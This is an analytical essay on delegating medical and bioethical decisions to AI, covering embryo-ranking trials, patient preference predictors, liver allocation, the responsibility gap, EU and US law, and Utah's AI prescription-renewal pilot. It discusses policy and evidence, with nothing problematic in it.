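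Some clinicians seem to learn from AI instead. In the 2025 Nairobi study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see it, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those who could not. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians had begun to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Part of the fall may have come from clinicians learning to write notes that the software was less likely to mark red. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so she has to think first, whereas the colonoscopy software can mark the screen before the doctor has noticed anything herself.

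Loss of skill would matter even in a hospital where the AI never broke down. The AI in the earlier example errs in 5 per cent of cases. If a doctor catches half of those errors but overrules 2 per cent of the AI's correct advice, the final error rate is 4.4 per cent, so her check makes patients safer. If years of relying on the software reduce her catch rate to a third, then even though she still reviews every case and signs every decision, the error rate rises to 5.2 per cent and patients would be safer without her check.

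## Can AI settle questions in bioethics?

AI can settle some of the facts in a bioethical dispute, but those involved often agree on the facts and disagree about what outcome would be good. When a radiologist and an AI system read a mammogram differently, a biopsy or the next few years will usually show which was right. But two doctors might agree that a woman with severe brain damage has a 5 per cent chance of ever speaking again, and still disagree about whether to continue her treatment. No later test will resolve that disagreement, so developers have no agreed answers for training a system or counting its errors.

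There may still be a right answer. The Catholic Church holds that reason can discover moral truths, and *Dignitas Personae* (2008), an instruction on bioethics from the Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, makes that claim about the respect owed to embryos. But many thoughtful people have reasoned about embryos and reached other conclusions, so a developer has to choose whose answers the software will learn.

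*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained an early program called MedEthEx on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also marked the response she thought right overall. The program derived a rule that fitted all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It needed one definite verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it predicted what its trainer would have advised.

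Today's language models have learned from many writers and can present both sides of an argument. A hospital that wants a single answer still needs someone to decide how much weight to give each side.

### Ranking embryos

Fertility clinics use AI to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb first, a task that sounds like bioethics but has an agreed measure of success. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), embryologists fertilise eggs in a laboratory and grow the embryos for several days. They usually have to choose between embryos, and traditionally do so by grading each one's appearance under a microscope. If everyone accepts that the aim is a pregnancy, the clinic soon finds out whether the choice succeeded.

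One AI system, iDAScore, scores embryos from time-lapse images taken inside the incubator. Lassen, Kragh and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection*, trained and tested version 2.0 on 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. The researchers all worked for Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore. The system scores an embryo that led to a pregnancy higher than one that did not between 62 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the day of transfer, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

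Embryo Predict, a newer system from Alife Health, needs only one image of each embryo. According to the FDA (2026), which cleared it for sale in May, the software standardises and crops the image, then six neural networks score the embryo's appearance. A simple statistical formula combines that result with the patient's age, the embryo's age in days and whether the egg came from a donor, and gives the embryologist a number between 0 and 1.

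Researchers have compared each system with ordinary grading in a randomised trial. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of iDAScore at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. Alife Health tested Embryo Predict at seven American clinics in the LOTUS trial. Like the Swedish mammogram trial, both tested whether AI was non-inferior, which here meant that the pregnancy rate could fall by no more than a set margin.

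| | iDAScore trial | LOTUS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 1,066 | 283 |
| Pregnant, with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnant, ordinary grading | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | −1.7 (−7.7 to 4.3) | +4.9 (−5.7 to 15.6) |
| Largest fall the investigators would accept | 5 points | 10 points |
| Non-inferior? | Not shown | Yes |

Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, treats these as divergent results and concludes that clinics should judge each system separately. That advice is sensible, but the trials reached opposite verdicts because they used different margins. LOTUS would also have failed with a 5-point margin, since its data are compatible with a fall of 5.7 points, and iDAScore would have passed with a 10-point margin. Neither trial showed that AI raises the pregnancy rate, as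 the FDA acknowledges for LOTUS in its summary of the trial. Deciding how large a fall to accept in exchange for faster work is a value judgement, and the two groups of investigators made different ones.

The iDAScore trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. In the AI group, the software and the ordinary method picked the same embryo for 66 per cent of women, so the software could make a difference only for the remaining third. If the overall gap of 1.7 points is real, it implies a gap of about 5 points among those women. Illingworth and colleagues estimated that a conclusive trial would need around 7,800 participants. Live births, which parents care about more than early pregnancies, occurred in 39.8 per cent of the AI group and 43.5 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The clear benefit was speed, as assessing the embryos on day five took 21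 seconds with the software and about three and a half minutes without it.

Even a much better ranking would have limited benefits. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* points out that when a clinic freezes all of a woman's embryos and transfers them one at a time, the ranking changes only their order. If she continues until she has used them all, her chance of eventually having a baby should be the same. A good ranking could still spare her months of waiting and perhaps a miscarriage.

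Some clinics charge for AI embryo ranking anyway. *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) describes a British group that charges £995 a cycle for its own AI tool. The group relies on its own staff's studies of past patients, which found a marginal gain. In the Netherlands, clinics may not charge insured patients for unproven extras.

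### The Church's objection to the procedure

The Church's published reasons for opposing this use of AI concern IVF itself rather than AI. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), usually known as *Donum vitae*, gives two reasons for rejecting IVF. Clinics commonly destroy or freeze the embryos they do not transfer, and the Church holds that people must treat an embryo as a person from conception. IVF also separates conception from sex between husband and wife. The Congregation said the second reason would apply even if clinics took every precaution to keep embryos alive.

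Neither instruction rejects a technique for being artificial. In 2008 the Congregation approved hormone treatment for infertility and surgery to unblock the fallopian tubes, because these help a couple to conceive through sex. It condemned genetic testing of embryos before transfer, because clinics use the results to eliminate embryos with defects or of the unwanted sex. It also objected more generally that IVF treats embryos as cells to be "used, selected and discarded". That objection applies to any ranking that decides which embryos a clinic throws away, including one based on photographs instead of genetic tests.

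*Donum vitae* names doctors and biologists as the people who hold power in the same sentence that describes "the domination of technology over the origin and destiny of the human person", a phrase that could pass for a warning about AI. If a clinic replaced its software with an embryologist, all of these objections would remain. Neither instruction gives a couple who accept IVF a reason to prefer a person's ranking to a machine's. Embryo ranking is therefore a poor example for Balestrero's warning about delegation, even though he would presumably oppose the practice.

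Software that learns to predict pregnancy could also learn to favour an unintended trait, such as sex, and an embryologist looking at a score would not notice. Illingworth and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference between the groups in the ratio of boys to girls.

People no longer agree about the aim once a company ranks embryos by something other than the chance of pregnancy. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about height, body mass index and intelligence. Researchers could check the accuracy of those predictions once the children grew up, but that would not show whether parents ought to prefer a taller child. In 2008 the Congregation raised a similar problem about genetic enhancement when it asked who could establish which changes counted as improvements, a question people can find hard whether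 or not they share its view of IVF.

### Guessing what an unconscious patient would want

Suppose a man of 70 is unconscious after a stroke. Doctors can keep him alive with a feeding tube, but he will probably be severely disabled. In many countries his family must try to make the choice he would have made, rather than the one they prefer or think is best for him. This standard is called substituted judgement. Written instructions would help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave none, and that those who do often fail to foresee the choice that arises.

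Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' preferences. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which they were wrong about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Making these predictions is also distressing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes relatives who feel solely responsible for a life-or-death prediction that they must make on limited information.

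The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy in 2014, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, values and experience of illness, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. Rid and Wendler thought it could predict an average person's wishes at least as accurately as relatives do.

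Even if most men of his age and religion would refuse the tube, this man may have disagreed with them all his life. Critics say that using such correlations threatens his autonomy, because the decision should reflect his own values. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that partly meets this criticism. Developers would adapt a language model to the patient's own digital traces, such as his social media posts, so that the prediction drew on things he had written. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this personalised predictor (P4) as well, but proposes another AI tool instead.

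A personal record is better evidence than a census category, but it may contain little useful information. Ten years of posts about football and grandchildren give some idea of what a man enjoys, but very little of whether he could bear to live without those things. Researchers would also struggle to measure the software's accuracy. They can ask conscious people what they would want after a stroke and compare the answers with the predictions, but an unconscious man can never confirm that the prediction about him was right.

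Suppose the prediction is nevertheless perfectly calibrated, so that when it gives a 15 per cent chance that a patient would want treatment, 15 per cent of such patients really would. The family still has to decide what to do with the number. They could make two mistakes: withholding treatment he would have wanted, or giving treatment he would have refused. Let *p* be the chance that he would want it, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected harm is smaller with treatment whenever

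*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *k* is 1 and the family should agree to treatment only when the chance is above 50 per cent, so at 15 per cent they should refuse. A family that thinks letting him die against his wishes would be nine times as bad as keeping him alive against them has a threshold of 10 per cent and should agree, even though the software has given both families the same correct figure. No survey of patients' treatment choices can supply the value of *k* for this man, and someone who had seen a parent kept alive for years in a condition she dreaded might put it below 1.

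A further objection is that predicting a person's consent does not replace obtaining it. A bank that could predict with 95 per cent accuracy which customers would accept a loan would still need their signatures. Consent matters partly because the person must give it and can withhold it for reasons nobody foresaw.

Supporters of the predictor can reply that the unconscious man cannot consent, and that his wife's guess is not his consent either. This reply is good if the software only gives his wife more evidence, but weaker if a hospital wants the software to replace her. Many people would want their spouse to decide, even if the spouse might guess wrong, because they trust that person to make the decision and not just to predict what they would want. A patient could also settle the matter beforehand by writing that he wants the hospital to follow the predictor. The software's authority would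 then come from him, and its accuracy would matter only because he had chosen to rely on it.

If his wife reads the prediction and then decides, she has used it as advice. But if a patient has no family and no written instructions, a hospital might adopt a policy of following the prediction. If no doctor looked further into the matter, the hospital would have delegated the decision to the software. Doctors also have the least information about what these patients would want, so they would find the predictor most useful in the cases where the Church would most object to it.

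### Who gets the liver

Britain already uses a statistical formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to decide which patient is offered a donated liver. The score is not an AI system of the kind that reads scans or writes text, but an AI system could contain the same sort of value choice, and the choice would be harder to see.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with the transplant than without it. Since March 2018, a national list has ranked patients by this difference when a liver comes from a brain-dead donor. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that researchers simulated several rules before the change and found that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life across the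 population.

Critics say the score has disadvantaged younger patients because it counts only the life that a patient would gain in the first five years. Young patients often survive longer without a transplant, so they can gain less within that period, and the decades they might live afterwards are not counted.

In an invented example, over the next five years a 30-year-old woman would live on average for 3.5 years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 62-year-old man would live for 1.5 years without one and 4.2 with one. Over their whole lives, the transplant would give her 30 more years and him 12.

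| Rule | Woman, 30 | Man, 62 | Who gets the liver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need: shortest survival without a transplant | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | The man |
| Outcome: longest survival with a transplant, up to five years | 4.7 years | 4.2 years | The woman |
| Benefit within five years | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | The man |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 years | 12 years | The woman |

The medical forecasts are the same in every row. The man wins under two rules and the woman under the other two, and none of the rules mentions age. The people who chose a five-year horizon may have had a good reason, since longer forecasts are less reliable. But their choice also affected which patients were likely to die waiting, and a surgeon or patient couldn't see that from the final score.

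Even if an AI system predicted both patients' survival to the day, doctors would still have to choose a row of the table, and they do not agree on which. *Benefit in liver transplantation* contrasts ranking by benefit with the "sickest first" principle, under which the next liver goes to whoever is most likely to die without it. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count. The Church's teaching that every person has equal dignity doesn't settle the choice either, because it applies to both patients and there is only one liver.

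Better prediction can create new disputes. Researchers have discussed adding forecasts of patients' behaviour to the criteria for allocating livers, which could save more years of life if the forecasts were good. But if software could tell fairly reliably who would stop taking the medicines that protect a new liver, doctors would face the new question of whether a patient should lose his place because of something he has not yet done.

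### A chatbot and an ethicist

People may nevertheless want AI advice on such questions, and experiments suggest that they value it. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to readers' moral problems in his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

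In an earlier experiment, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without revealing which was which (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality. Competing with Appiah is a harder test, because he is a professional philosopher who has spent years explaining moral problems to the public.

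These ratings are evidence that a language model can write moral advice that readers find sensible and well argued, and that machine-written advice need not sound cold or shallow. Someone who cannot afford a counsellor, or is too ashamed to ask a friend, may welcome such advice.

The ratings do not show that the advice was right. Participants who called an answer "correct" were giving their own opinion, and they may have preferred it because it was clearer, more tactful or closer to what they already believed. Appiah sometimes has to tell a reader something unwelcome, and he might be rated lower for doing it well. Impressions of expertise can also depend on things unrelated to ethics. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow a machine's ethical recommendations depends on how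 intelligent it seems, and that cues such as its voice may affect that impression.

In medicine, clinical trials can correct such impressions. A patient may be charmed by a doctor whose treatments do not work, but researchers can count how many patients recover. They have no comparable way to count how many of Appiah's readers did the right thing, which limits what anyone can prove about his expertise or the model's. Philosophers have long disputed whether moral expertise exists at all, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that it does.

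Even undoubted expertise would not give an expert the right to decide. In *Donum vitae* the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith wrote that scientific competence does not entitle a biologist or doctor to "decide on people's origin and destiny". Many people who reject the Church's views on IVF would agree that an excellent ethicist has no authority to choose for the man with the stroke, whose wife has that authority even if she has never studied philosophy.

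A chatbot might still help her by suggesting an option that she and the doctors had missed, such as trying the feeding tube for a month and then reviewing the decision. An argument is no better or worse for having come from a machine, so she can judge the suggestion on its merits without believing that the model has a conscience or knowing how many people preferred its advice to Appiah's.

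## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong?

When a medical AI system harms a patient, the patient can usually sue the doctor who signed off on the decision, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. But few laws ensure that someone considers the patient's case before the decision takes effect. Philosophers also disagree about whether it would be fair to blame any of these parties.

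### A mistake that nobody controlled

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. His premise was that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently.

With ordinary machines, this condition shows who is to blame. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Instructions, even unwritten ones, pass control from the maker to the user by explaining what the product will do.

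Learning software upsets this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it, but one who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning after its release, its behaviour also depends on people and situations the programmer never saw. Neither the maker nor the user then controls what it does, so Matthias thought it unjust to hold either responsible for a particular mistake. He also thought society would not give these machines up, which leaves a gap in responsibility for their mistakes.

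One of Matthias's examples was software that looked for lung cancer in biopsy samples in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also meant more false alarms. It might tell a healthy man that he has cancer, and he might sell his business before anyone finds the mistake. According to Matthias, the programmer did the best he could and cannot justly be blamed. In a footnote, Matthias considered having an expert check every result, but rejected the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

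That footnote is now out of date, since the Swedish clinics in the mammogram trial had radiologists read every scan and used AI to save some of their time. But a version of his point still holds, because the more carefully an expert checks each result, the less time the software saves. A hospital that buys AI to cut costs therefore has a reason to make those checks less thorough.

The designers in the example did control how many false alarms to accept for each cancer caught, and the man can ask them to defend that choice. Matthias replied that statistics do not guarantee against a particular error. But doctors answer for prescribing a drug even though they cannot predict which patient will react badly to it.

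Tigard (2020) denied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If the harm can be traced to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, there is nobody it would be right to blame, so there is still no gap.

For the man with the false diagnosis, the first half of the dilemma means looking harder for a human fault. Perhaps the hospital never tested the software on patients like him, or a manager ignored complaints about false alarms. The second half is harder to accept, because he may agree that nobody deserves punishment and still want his money back, an explanation and some assurance that the same error won't happen to the next patient.

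Tigard answers at least some of this. In a passage that *Find the Gap* quotes, he wrote that we often hold people to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past", not because they deserve to suffer. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, added that there are often good reasons not to excuse people, and that someone may take responsibility even when they are not to blame. A hospital director could do this by explaining the error, paying for it and withdrawing the software. Matthias might object to making the hospital pay, because he treated legal liability together with moral blame. But he also noted that society already shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, for example through taxes and insurance, so the man could be compensated without blaming anyone.

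*Owning Decisions* draws another distinction that matters more for Balestrero's warning, between accountability (whom to blame or sanction) and attributability (whether an action expresses something about the person who did it). A law can create accountability just by requiring a signature. A doctor who signs 300 AI readings in an hour is accountable for all of them, but hardly any are attributable to her, because she formed no view about the patients.

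### What European law asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret, ignore or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

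Most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment will count as high-risk. Software qualifies if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess it before sale, as with software that reads mammograms. The Act separately lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for health services. It exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so Article 14 will not apply to the systems that choose hypotheses and run experiments by themselves, although "scientific decision-making" was the broadest part of Balestrero's concern.

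These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, legislators postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will ensure only that people have the opportunity to exercise judgement. A radiologist must be able to overrule the software, but the article does not require her to look at each scan or set how long she should have to do so. A clinic that gives her twelve seconds per scan could argue that it complies, provided she has the training and the authority. Legislators wrote a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, but did not extend it to cancer diagnosis. Under that rule, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

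Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is needed for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Health data have extra protection, so a hospital that uses them for such a decision normally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

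Much depends on the word "solely". European data protection authorities advise that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a score might be making automated decisions even though a doctor signs each one. The court was not considering medicine, and a hospital could reply that its doctors follow the score because it is usually right. Still, of the rules discussed here, this one deals most directly with what people do with a machine's output.

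The right to contest a decision protects some patients better than others. A woman the software calls back for tests knows something has happened and can ask for a doctor, but one it wrongly clears gets a reassuring letter and has no reason to object.

If she later sues, a new EU directive on defective products may help her. It covers software, including AI, that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. She will not have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and harmed her. A court may presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a maker can't simply plead that the software changed by itself. This deals with much of the practical side of Matthias's problem, because she can be compensated without proving that anyone was to blame. But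 software that misses one cancer in eight, as its maker disclosed, is not necessarily defective. A patient harmed by an expected kind of error may have no claim against the maker, and she would then have to show that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

### Who may refuse to pay for care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when they review requests for treatment, but bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

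Under the law, insurers can let software approve requests on its own. That makes sense if the main danger is that insurers will use AI to save money by refusing care, since patients rarely complain about an approval. Allowing automatic approvals is consistent with the Vatican's objection to choosing patients mainly by cost, but not with its broader rule that people must make treatment decisions.

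SB 1120 requires more than a clinician's signature. It also names what the clinician has to consider, which is harder to enforce. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If ProPublica's report is right, doctors signed all of these refusals, almost always without using their own judgement. A regulator could find this out from the insurer's computer logs, but not from its letters to patients.

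A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, raises the same question. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for nursing-home care too early. The software estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing him with similar past patients. According to the complaint, managers expected staff to keep patients' stays close to the estimate, whatever the patients' doctors advised. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care, and its medical directors make coverage decisions under the government's criteria.

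The families also alleged that the algorithm is wrong 90 per cent of the time, because patients win about nine in ten appeals. That is weak evidence, because by the complaint's own figures patients appeal only about 0.2 per cent of refusals, and those who do probably have unusually strong cases. The low rate of appeal is more troubling than the 90 per cent, because it suggests that a right to contest a refusal does little for people who are old, ill and about to leave a nursing home.

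In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families can argue that the company broke a promise if software made those decisions instead. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and the families' central allegation remains unproven. SB 1120 would not have settled the case, because these patients had Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of the federal insurance for older people, and federal rules override most state law on those plans.

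### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

California forbids insurers this kind of delegation, but Utah chose to test it for a different task, renewing prescriptions. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew them under an agreement with the state. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

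The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug for certain chronic conditions. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injectables. According to Medical Economics (2026), the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring.

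For each request, the software must verify the medicine, ask about side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and assess whether the drug still works. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes how the doctor's role shrinks in three steps.

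| Phase | When a doctor reviews the AI's renewals | If the doctor does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Before any prescription reaches the pharmacy | The patient gets no renewal |
| Two | Soon after the AI has issued the prescription | The renewal stands |
| Three | In a random sample | The renewal stands |

In phase one, the AI only supports the decision. From phase two onwards it makes the decision, because the patient may already have the pills by the time a doctor reviews the case. Doctors may never review most cases, since Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of them in phase two.

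The first five months of results come from phase one. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors accepted 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the remaining 65 or so. A second doctor reviewed those and usually agreed with the AI, leaving about 22 that neither doctor approved. The doctors considered 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as welcoming that caution in a new system.

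These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, the sample was small, and only the disagreements were reviewed again. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first had accepted. Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy because a doctor who has stopped paying attention will agree with wrong recommendations too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". The state has begun an independent review of the results. It could also test the doctors by adding deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch.

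If the AI performs the same way in phase two and doctors sample 10 per cent of its renewals, they will see about two of the 22 doubtful ones. The state can use random sampling to estimate how often the software makes mistakes, but sampling won't protect most of the patients affected.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. Access matters because a patient may forget to mention a kidney problem that her doctor has written down.

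In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, a task they called "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*). The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer for phase one, but it doesn't justify the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot.

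A better defence is that the patient's doctor has already chosen the drug, and the AI only continues it within limits that people set, much like the insulin pump. The board would reply that a renewal is when a doctor notices that an antidepressant has stopped working. But many patients don't get that attention now, and some run out of blood-pressure pills while they wait for an appointment.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. It also preserves the legal remedies of patients and third parties, so anyone harmed by a renewal can still sue. Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed. It must also report complaints and known injuries to the state, which can end the pilot at any time.

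Those terms of the contract do not settle what the injured patient would have to prove. In phase one, she could sue the doctor who approved the renewal for negligence. Later there may be no such doctor, and a court would have to decide whether to treat the software as a product, treat it as a kind of doctor, or judge the conduct of the company behind it. Michelle Mello of Stanford called the contract murky on accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned that a vendor could change its system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

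The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Its 12-month term began at signing, but sources disagree on that date. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* gives October 2025, while the medical board gives January 2026. Utah still seems interested. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reported that two large local health systems had signed on.

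### Consent, and responsibility shared by everyone

In February 2026, Italy's national bioethics committee (Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica), which advises the government, adopted an opinion on consent and responsibility with one abstention. *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) distinguishes AI that supports a diagnosis from AI that supplements or monitors treatment. Under the opinion, a patient should give specific consent to the first, because the software affects the clinical decision. For the second, consent to the treatment as a whole is mostly enough. In both cases, the doctor should tell the patient that the hospital is using AI, what part it plays, and that its results are probabilities and can be wrong.

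This would tell many patients something they don't know now. It would not ensure that a doctor thinks about their case, and it could mean that the patient signs off on the decision as well as the doctor. The committee recognises this danger and notes that consent forms are sometimes incomplete, hard to understand or too long. It also admits that doctors may struggle to explain how a system reached its result, so it asks for clinically relevant reasons rather than a full account of the algorithm.

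The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, accepts that this kind of understanding has limits. Its October 2025 statement allows for "consent by governance" where patients cannot realistically grasp the technology, according to the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica. As well as giving their own consent, patients would rely on doctors, hospitals and regulators to protect their rights and use their data properly. Most people already rely on others for aeroplane safety, and they can trust an airline partly because investigators publish what went wrong after a crash. A hospital that asks for the same trust would have to be as open about its software's mistakes.

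The Italian committee holds that a human must still make the final decision. It fears that doctors will follow the software because that is easier to defend in court than their own opinion. It also fears that doctors who expect to take the blame for an algorithm's errors will order needless tests to protect themselves. Both fears are reasonable, but a law that punishes doctors for following bad advice encourages needless tests, while one that excuses them encourages doctors to follow the software for legal protection.

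The committee therefore wants legislators to spread responsibility among doctors, hospitals, developers and manufacturers, and notes that the AI Act does not resolve medical liability. This is fairer than holding only the last person who signed responsible, since she may have had no say in which software the hospital bought or how many scans she had to read in an hour. But it also lets each party blame the other three. Leo XIV's demand that people be able to identify who must justify a decision is more useful to a patient, who needs to know which party to contact.

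## What did the UN do, and how has the Holy See pressed the point since?

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development adopted two resolutions at the end of its April 2026 session, and neither mentions human oversight of AI or who should make scientific decisions. The Economic and Social Council approved both in July without debate. The Holy See has kept raising the subject, and by July it was asking for human oversight of every critical choice an automated system makes. Its most detailed proposals to governments, however, concern weapons.

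### Two resolutions about access

The first resolution reviews progress since the World Summit on the Information Society. In it, the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development mostly discusses AI as something that poor countries lack. The delegates noted with great concern that many developing countries are far from having the capacity to develop AI or benefit from it. They encouraged partnerships to train people, share models and data, and widen access to computing power. They also welcomed two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

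The second resolution, on science and technology in general, comes a little closer to Balestrero's concern. In its preamble, which gives reasons for acting but contains no requests, the delegates stressed that AI should be "ethical, safe and inclusive" and should respect human rights law. In the requests themselves, they encouraged governments to ensure the ethical and responsible use of emerging technologies, and encouraged the commission itself to raise awareness of the risks and act to reduce them. A health ministry could let software choose patients' treatment and still claim to be following the resolution.

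The first resolution uses the term "decision-making" only when referring to duplicated UN procedures and to the data that governments need for their policies.

This doesn't mean that the delegates considered the warning and rejected it. They settled the texts in informal consultations, and the second resolution asked next year's negotiators to work from the present text, "retaining the equilibrium reached in previous years". A three-minute statement from an observer was unlikely to upset that equilibrium. The objections in the commission's report were about other things. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gap between men's and women's access to technology, and Brazil objected to conditions on technology transfer.

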